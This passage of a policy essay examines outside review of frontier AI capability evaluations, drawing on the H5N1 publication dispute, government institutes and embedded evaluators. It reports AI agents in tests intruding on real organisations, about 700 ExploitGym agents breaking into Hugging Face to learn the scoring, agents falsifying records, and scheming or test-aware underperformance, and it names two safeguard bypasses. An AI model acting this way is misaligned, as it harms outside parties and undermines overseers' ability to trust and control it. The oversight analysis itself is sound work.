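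In January 2012, board members explained that they had made a recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences because the potential harm was unusually large. The journals agreed to it, although *Science* wanted a written plan for giving the details to every responsible scientist who asked. That month, 39 flu researchers, including Kawaoka and Fouchier, also began a 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, which ended up lasting about a year.

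The secure system was never set up, for both legal and practical reasons. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that export controls restrict the international transfer of technology with weapons uses. They normally exempt basic research, but only if the researchers share their results openly. When the two teams agreed to limit who could read the details, they lost the exemption and could no longer talk freely to colleagues abroad. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that there was also no good way to share the details internationally, and that no agency was willing to take on the job. Officials told the board that it could not share the details selectively, so the only options were to publish in full or not at all.

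Opinion had also begun to shift toward publication. At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers, unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further scientific revision.

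The eighteen experts had read the same papers and heard the same briefing, but they disagreed about how dangerous the material was. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority called Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that they would be of much use for surveillance soon. The disagreement was partly factual, because the majority did not think the mutations produced a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air, while the minority thought that Fouchier's virus appeared to be both.

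Nobody can say how much of the change of mind came from the new evidence and how much from the lack of a middle option. GBH reported that the missing option was one big reason for the second recommendation. According to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity Issues*, some critics alleged that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had planned a biased agenda to get the papers published, and an NIH official rejected the charge in a long letter. The microbiologist David Relman, who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) that similar cases would arise. *Nature*'s editor said he did not think anyone knew how to handle them.

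The US health secretary and the head of the NIH accepted the new recommendation, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reports. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Dutch export controls delayed Fouchier's paper, which *Science* published in June.

Afterwards, the US government concentrated on reviewing experiments before they began, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes. A March 2012 policy required agencies to scrutinise proposals that involved both any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and any of seven worrying effects. A 2013 framework for H5N1 research set seven conditions for funding, including that the researchers expected to share their results broadly. The government therefore largely avoided the problem of restricted sharing, because it would not fund work whose results had to stay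 secret. In 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories, it paused funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It issued further policies in 2017 and 2024, again only for research it funded.

That approach won't work for dangerous capability evaluations. Developers pay for most of them, and cancelling a test because its results would be hazardous means releasing a model without knowing what it can do. Reviewers therefore need the kind of controlled access that the US government failed to set up in 2012 and that both the majority and minority of the board considered essential.

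The abandoned plan had to serve flu researchers and health officials around the world, but an evaluation needs only a few reviewers, so the plan's failure is less discouraging than it looks. Restricted reading did work on that smaller scale for the March meeting, when officials obtained export licences so that foreign experts could read paper copies, which they had to return. The process was slow and clumsy, and an international panel reviewing an AI model could face similar legal trouble unless someone arranged the permissions in advance.

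### How long a secret has to last

Some secrets only need to last until defenders have acted. Suppose a model found a weakness in a cipher that banks use. Secrecy would be easier to justify than for the bird flu papers, because engineers can replace a weak cipher on a schedule, which isn't possible with human immunity. The developer could show the finding to a few outside cryptographers and publish the details once most users had switched to another cipher. Until then, everyone else would have to rely on those cryptographers to say how serious the weakness was.

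The harm of a leak also depends on how soon others would make the same discovery. If they would find the weakness in six months anyway, a leak gives attackers a head start of up to six months. That could still be very serious, but keeping reviewers out for years after that would protect very little.

### When evaluators are the weak point

Evaluators are attractive targets, since one organisation may hold several developers' secrets and have access to models that the public cannot use. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes extensive precautions. Staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename, and only the researchers testing it can see its answers. New employees practise responding to awkward questions, because even confirming that METR lacks access to a model reveals information.

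In March, attackers stole a credential that let them use public models through METR's account. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 in credits, which the models' developer had given METR. METR was used to running very large tests and did not notice at first. In May, other attackers began a sustained campaign against its public-facing systems, possibly in search of access to frontier models. During the same period, a flaw left some sensitive model outputs accessible in principle until an independent security researcher reported it. METR believes nobody took sensitive data in either incident, but it calls both near misses and has since hired a head of security.

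METR's internal barriers explain part of this outcome. The attackers stole the credential of a researcher who had no access to sensitive material, so they could not get any from that account. In May the barriers were less effective, because someone had accidentally put sensitive outputs in a database meant for ordinary ones.

Contractors create similar risks. In April, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, having gained access partly through a member who was a contractor for Anthropic. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor.

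Outside testing can also do harm without any leak. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 search of 141,006 of the company's cybersecurity test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. A test environment run by an outside partner, Irregular, had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three before it published the account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

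Both companies could have caught the mistake by checking the connection beforehand or watching the tests as they ran. Government tests can go wrong too. Days before Anthropic's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its tests had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Here the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

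Anthropic paused third-party cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under stricter conditions. It now asks testers to block internet access by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor each run as it happens, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, in the major security drive it started in April.

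These accidents happened because outsiders were running powerful models with reduced safeguards. A reviewer who only reads the records of a test can leak them, but cannot cause this kind of accident.

### A break-even rule

Whoever decides whether to admit another reviewer can compare the harm that the reviewer might prevent with the harm that a leak might cause. The reviewer should be admitted only if:

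(chance the evaluation is wrong) × (added chance of catching it) × (chance the catch changes the decision) × (harm avoided) > (chance of a leak) × (harm of the leak)

An evaluation is "wrong" here if it gives a false negative.

Here is how the rule works with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the evaluation missed a dangerous ability, a 15% chance that the reviewer would catch such a miss, and a 50% chance that a catch would change the developer's decision. If a bad release would do 100 units of harm, the expected benefit of admitting the reviewer is 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.75 units. If the material has a 1% chance of leaking and a leak could also do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. That is more than the expected benefit, so the reviewer should not see the material.

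Now suppose the developer removes the most hazardous parts. The reviewer's chance of catching an error falls to 10%, so the benefit falls to 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5. But a leak would now do only 20 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and the reviewer should be admitted. Adding the hazardous parts back would raise the benefit by 0.25 and the expected harm by 0.8. Applying the rule to each piece of material therefore makes more sense than deciding once whether a person is trustworthy.

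In the first example, the harm avoided and the harm of the leak are equal, so they cancel out. The reviewer should be admitted if the chance of a leak is below 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.0075, or 0.75%. Cutting that chance from 1% to 0.5% would therefore change the decision from excluding the reviewer to admitting them. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries that might achieve this, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file a reviewer opens, and supervised reading rooms. Confidentiality agreements may discourage a reviewer from talking, but they don't stop a thief from breaking into the reviewer's computer.

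If the reviewer will also run the model, the right-hand side should include an added term for the expected harm from accidents, which is (chance of an accident) × (harm of the accident).

### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies to one reviewer at a time, but the errors that reviewers find can overlap. A second virologist will probably notice many of the same errors as the first, while someone from another field may notice different ones. The table extends the example with more invented numbers.

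| Reviewer and material | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Admit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer, all material | 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.75 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | No |
| First reviewer, less hazardous material | 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 | Yes |
| Second reviewer from the same field, less hazardous material | 0.10 × 0.03 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.15 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 | No |
| Second reviewer from another field, less hazardous material | 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.4 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 | Yes |

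The chance of a leak keeps growing with each added reviewer. If ten reviewers each have an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The rule therefore favours a small group of people with different skills. This is a narrower version of extended peer review than Funtowicz and Ravetz had in mind.

A more serious problem is that nobody has the numbers needed to weigh the risk. For the bird flu research, Gottron and Shea found no accepted method for estimating the probabilities of benefit and harm, and thought analysts could reach different but equally valid conclusions. The US government later commissioned a formal risk-benefit analysis of such experiments, which Gryphon Scientific delivered in 2016. According to Epstein, a group of scientists including Kawaoka and Fouchier had already objected that such analyses were hard to do accurately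 because research results are often unexpected.

Evaluators' track record is too short to give a precise estimate of the chance of a leak. Suppose that ten evaluators had each worked for three years without leaking anything hazardous. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, those 30 clean years are still consistent with a leak chance of up to about 3/30, or 10% a year, for each evaluator. This also assumes that someone would have noticed a leak. The 1% in the examples could easily be too low by a factor of ten, and could just as easily be too high.

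The rule is still useful without reliable numbers, because it shows which disagreements matter. If a developer and an outside expert both think that a reviewer should see the redacted records, they don't need to agree on the exact risk. If their answers differ only because one puts the chance of a leak at 2% and the other at 0.2%, they should examine the reviewer's security first.

The rule also leaves out legitimacy. It counts no benefit from a review that finds nothing, although people exposed to the risk have more reason to accept a decision if someone they trust has checked the evidence. It also adds up harms regardless of who suffers them, which gives a lot of influence to whoever fills in the numbers. Suppose 15 of the 20 units of harm from a leak were the developer's commercial losses. The expected harm to the public would be 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, and even the second reviewer from the same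 field, with a benefit of 0.15, would be worth admitting. A developer has an obvious reason to count all 20 units, so someone else should estimate the harm of a leak and list commercial losses separately.

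## Government institutes as reviewers

A developer has a reason to overstate the harm a leak would do. A government institute, a state body that tests AI models, could estimate that harm instead. Its staff can hold security clearances, taxpayers fund it, and it has no product to sell. The American and British institutes rely on developers to grant them access, while the European Union's AI Office can demand it by law.

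### How CAISI reviews a model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

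A review begins with an agreement between CAISI and the developer. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so five developers now take part, all voluntarily.

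Developers supply their models, often with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's staff test them, sometimes with evaluators from other parts of government, and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of officials who give it regular feedback. The founding members in 2024 included the Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce is a kind of extended peer review because it brings in people from other fields, but they all work for the same government.

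By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers can use the findings to fix their models. For example, CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic showed that users could bypass safeguards by claiming a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

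The public sees only some of the results. One full report is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then tested the model's abilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Because the test is private, developers cannot have trained on it, but outsiders have to trust CAISI that it is fair.

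The report also shows that a test with reduced safeguards can still leave some in place. When CAISI measured the abilities of the American models for comparison, it switched off the filters around them but kept their trained refusals. The models' scores may therefore be too low, and in this respect the published test fell short even of AL1, Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level. CAISI may have had better access in its confidential tests.

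### What has changed since May

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the work on cyber risks to other agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA are to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they first release it to trusted partners.

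A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still released a report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, and another assessment with its British counterpart on 23 July, but both concerned Chinese models and included American models only as comparisons. In November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

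CAISI has continued to work on methods in public. In October, Scale AI partnered with CAISI to publish DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI.) Outsiders can therefore criticise CAISI's advice to developers on running uplift trials, but they cannot see whether a particular American model's trial was any good.

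The new cyber tests are even less open. The administration finalised them in August, but according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026), an official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

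CAISI has also lost two directors. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

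### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. It too depends on developers' consent and cannot block a release. When the government set it up in 2023, ministers said it would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for a developer's decision to release one.

AISI has far more money than CAISI and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds $5 million a year from a temporary loan, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times that total. Together, the comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

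AISI's extra resources seem to help it find more vulnerabilities. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only a rough measure, because developers choose what to list and some of CAISI's findings may be classified. Still, the public often learns from developers' own documents what AISI found in an unreleased model.

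AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, which CAISI also uses, but keeps some test sets private. In October it issued technical guidance on gaps in how developers test frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). When it first published results, in May 2024, it referred to the five models by colour, so readers learned what models in general could do but not which company had a problem. It has since named models in some of its reports.

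*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' first results on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, giving defenders a few days' warning before the weights were due.

The institutes used two tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to build an attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

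| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts (the two best models) |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models, but its single complete attack matters more for safety than its average. One success in ten attempts is consistent, by the standard exact method, with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. An attacker can also keep trying, and if the true rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. They also said a real attack would be harder, because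 the simulation had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure there was a route through the network.

In the joint assessment, the institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on that test, while CAISI's report two weeks earlier gave it 21.4% with a margin of 0.9. The assessment does not explain the difference. A difference of this size does not change the result here, but it could for a model near a threshold, and a reader would need the institutes' records to find out which score was right.

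### Access by law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission powers that neither CAISI nor AISI has, and the Commission exercises them through its AI Office. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

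Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can start by demanding a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is among these models if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can request access to the model through the developer's usual interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

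A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it.

Starting with documents makes sense, because most of the weaknesses in Anthropic's virology trial could be seen by reading them. CAISI and AISI mostly run their own tests, which would not have revealed those weaknesses.

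The EU AI Office's main disadvantage is that it may have no right to examine a model before its release, because the AI Act's duties apply to developers that place a model on the EU market. CAISI has tested many unreleased models by agreement. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, covers some pre-release testing. National security also remains the responsibility of the member states, so the AI Office has no intelligence service of its own to tell it what attackers are planning.

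The Act also creates a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. The Commission chooses them for their knowledge of AI, and they must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which can lead to an evaluation. It can also ask the Commission to demand information it needs.

The panel can object to a model but cannot approve one, so capturing it would do limited damage. But it is a narrow version of extended peer review, because hospital staff and laboratory teachers would probably not qualify.

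### What a state reviewer knows

Government reviewers are strongest at the first step of an evaluation, the threat model. An independent evaluator has to guess which materials and skills a terrorist group already has, while an intelligence agency may know. The UK's AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Some tests are nearly impossible without government involvement. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret no matter who produces it, so only people with clearance can properly write or grade a realistic test of nuclear knowledge.

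But a classified threat model is hard to challenge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

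This would take time and money, but it is a good use of a second reviewer. The added risk of a leak should be small, and the centre could tell the public whether it agreed with the NSA without revealing the test. Its statement would not satisfy someone who distrusts the whole defence establishment, since the Defense Department would choose the centres.

A publicly funded institute does not depend on developers' fees, but it still needs their cooperation. A developer that dislikes CAISI's findings can hand over the next model later or with fewer documents, and CAISI has no legal remedy. SecureWorld points out that voluntary participation also lets companies help define what "safe AI" means. In the institutes' defence, all five developers take part, and NIST presents the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with fast-moving technology. Forcing developers to cooperate by law might make them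 less candid, at least at first.

Institutes also recruit from the companies they review. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and gave up his Anthropic shares to join CAISI. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led alignment research at OpenAI. This is partly unavoidable, because few other people have worked with frontier models. Rip's worry about developers controlling who becomes an expert therefore also applies to state reviewers.

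### Whom the reviewers answer to

Voters can remove a government and their representatives can question its officials, but neither can do the same to a private evaluator. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. The Associated Press reported in November that they had not resumed, so this oversight had so far produced few answers.

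The same chain of command lets politicians direct the reviewers, and Burns's removal is not the only sign of this. In 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The government could evidently restrict a model without the developer's consent. But according to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, and its findings had little influence on a decision that advisers and business leaders fought over.

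The Commerce Department has also cut the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*). The change followed a dispute about the Census Bureau and had no evident connection with AI, but CAISI is part of the same department.

A White House official defended the move, telling The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why CAISI's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions about AI. Some outsiders think the move could bring CAISI more attention and money, according to ABC News. They may be right, since tests are of little use if nobody with power reads the results. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the public would struggle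 to detect it while the reports stay secret.

A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make it harder for an administration to abolish the institute, but an administration could still ignore its results. Requiring the institute to publish at least a short conclusion on every released model, with hazardous details removed, would do more to expose political pressure. AISI has had less trouble so far, but British ministers have comparable control over it.

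The government is also a customer and a rival of the companies whose models it reviews. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". If CAISI reported that an Anthropic model was dangerous, readers would reasonably wonder whether the dispute had influenced it, even if its scientists had done everything right. The NSA's conflict is more direct, because it spies on foreign computer networks as well as protecting American ones. The NSA might want to use a model's hacking ability, or keep quiet about it, when a warning would make the public safer.

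The national security framing also affects what officials look for. The classified tests in the June order cover hacking, which leaves biological risks to CAISI, which has a smaller budget. NIST says its agreements are meant partly to improve understanding of "the state of international AI competition". When CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying it showed that "American AI dominates". The measurements may have been sound, but readers in China or Indonesia would have little reason to treat them as neutral.

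### Testing across borders

If a model cleared by one country's institute helped cause an epidemic or create a computer worm, the harm would spread to other countries. People there bear the risk but cannot vote for the governments that run CAISI and AISI. The EU gives a formal voice only to those in its 27 member states.

Joint testing eases this problem a little. When two institutes sign the same report, each can catch the other's mistakes, and a government that wants to soften a finding has to persuade its partner. The joint Kimi K3 assessment appeared during CAISI's reported pause, probably because it covered a Chinese model rather than because it had two signatories, since CAISI had published its report on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, alone. A joint report on an unreleased American model would better test whether partnership protects a report from being withheld. In 2024 the two institutes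 jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results.

Britain and the United States are also close allies, so a joint verdict from them adds little legitimacy in countries that distrust both. A wider network, which began work in 2024, includes institutes from Kenya, Singapore, Japan and South Korea. In one exercise, its members tested safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Testing in more languages can improve the evidence as well as its acceptance, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. But the members used models that were already available and focused on methods, so the exercise gave Kenya's institute no say over a dangerous capability evaluation of an unreleased model.

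Other countries would have a real check only if a developer and its government let foreign reviewers see the model before release. Export controls could obstruct this, as they did for the bird flu papers, and the United States has already shown that it will apply them to frontier models. Governments could negotiate export licences in advance for a few named foreign reviewers, who might work at the host institute and take home only their conclusions.

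## Independent evaluators working inside the companies

An independent evaluator is a non-governmental organisation that tests models or reviews a developer's evidence and that the developer does not own. Until recently, these organisations mostly tested nearly finished models through an interface, from their own offices. Some now carry out embedded assessments, in which they work inside the company but can take away only part of what they learn.

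METR first tried working inside a company in March 2026, at Anthropic. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators continuously, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised evaluators employee-like access too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of how such assessments could work. Jacob Charnock also led the proposal for access levels AL1 to AL3.

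### Why testing the finished model can come too late

Apollo Research is an evaluator that specialises in scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three limits of testing a model's final version. First, developers use their models internally, often long before release, and a model with the wrong goals could do serious damage in that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal these risks. Third, some models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well in evaluations and differently afterwards.

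Warning signs can also disappear during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated 2% of the time early in one stage of training and more than 20% of the time later. Scheming can likewise become more common during training and then disappear from the written reasoning, so a tester who sees only the final version may find no sign of it.

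These arguments are strongest for models that act against their developers. They are weaker for biological misuse, because an attacker will normally use the released model, which is the version evaluators test. But a model could recognise a virology test and deliberately underperform, and a reviewer with training records would be more likely to notice.

### The engagements so far

| Engagement | Team | Time | Subject | Access |
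|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 person | 3 weeks | Some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents | The live systems |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | 3 people | 6 days | How AI agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face | Agents' transcripts and messages, and interviews with staff |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 people | Ongoing | First report: how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools |
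| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 6 people | 4 months | Whether models undermine their own alignment or the controls on them | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits |

In March, a METR staff member attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that an outsider with access only to an interface would have missed it. But one person could cover only some of the systems, and the published account does not mention a test of whether Anthropic's staff respond to alarms quickly enough.

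In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a dangerous capability evaluation that tests hacking ability, on tens of thousands of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR to investigate what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

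The investigation also exposed a problem with the test. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks had the most reason to look for a way to cheat. Impossible tasks also make the scores misleading. If 35% of the tasks are impossible, a model that solves all the others scores only 65%, and a reader could wrongly conclude that it lacks a third of the ability. A reviewer with the test's documents could have raised the problem before anyone ran the test.

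The investigators had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then to give them more of it. They had about 285 transcripts at first and about 1,300 by the end. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not query the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. They also could not collect data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI set the investigation's date range, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to its own systems.

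The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and it could not rule out that its agents had lied. Some of the attackers had also falsified small parts of their own records. METR is therefore less confident in its account than it would be for a simpler incident, but it could not have done the work in the time available without AI help.

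Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but says it cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) therefore describes an arrangement in which outsiders see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. METR's current team at Anthropic has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

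The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. This engagement comes closest to a review of a dangerous capability evaluation, since developers test for the ability to do AI research, among other things. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation.

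Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI has no results yet. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards models for undermining their alignment or controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI withheld something important, readers could at least learn that the assessment had a gap.

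None of the four teams went in to review a biology or chemistry evaluation, so the case for embedding reviewers in those areas rests on analogy.

### Seven choices about how an assessment works

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they begin.

| Question | Options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, alignment, or other areas | At least monitoring, restrictions and alignment |
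| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
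| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | No one in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or the government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government if necessary |

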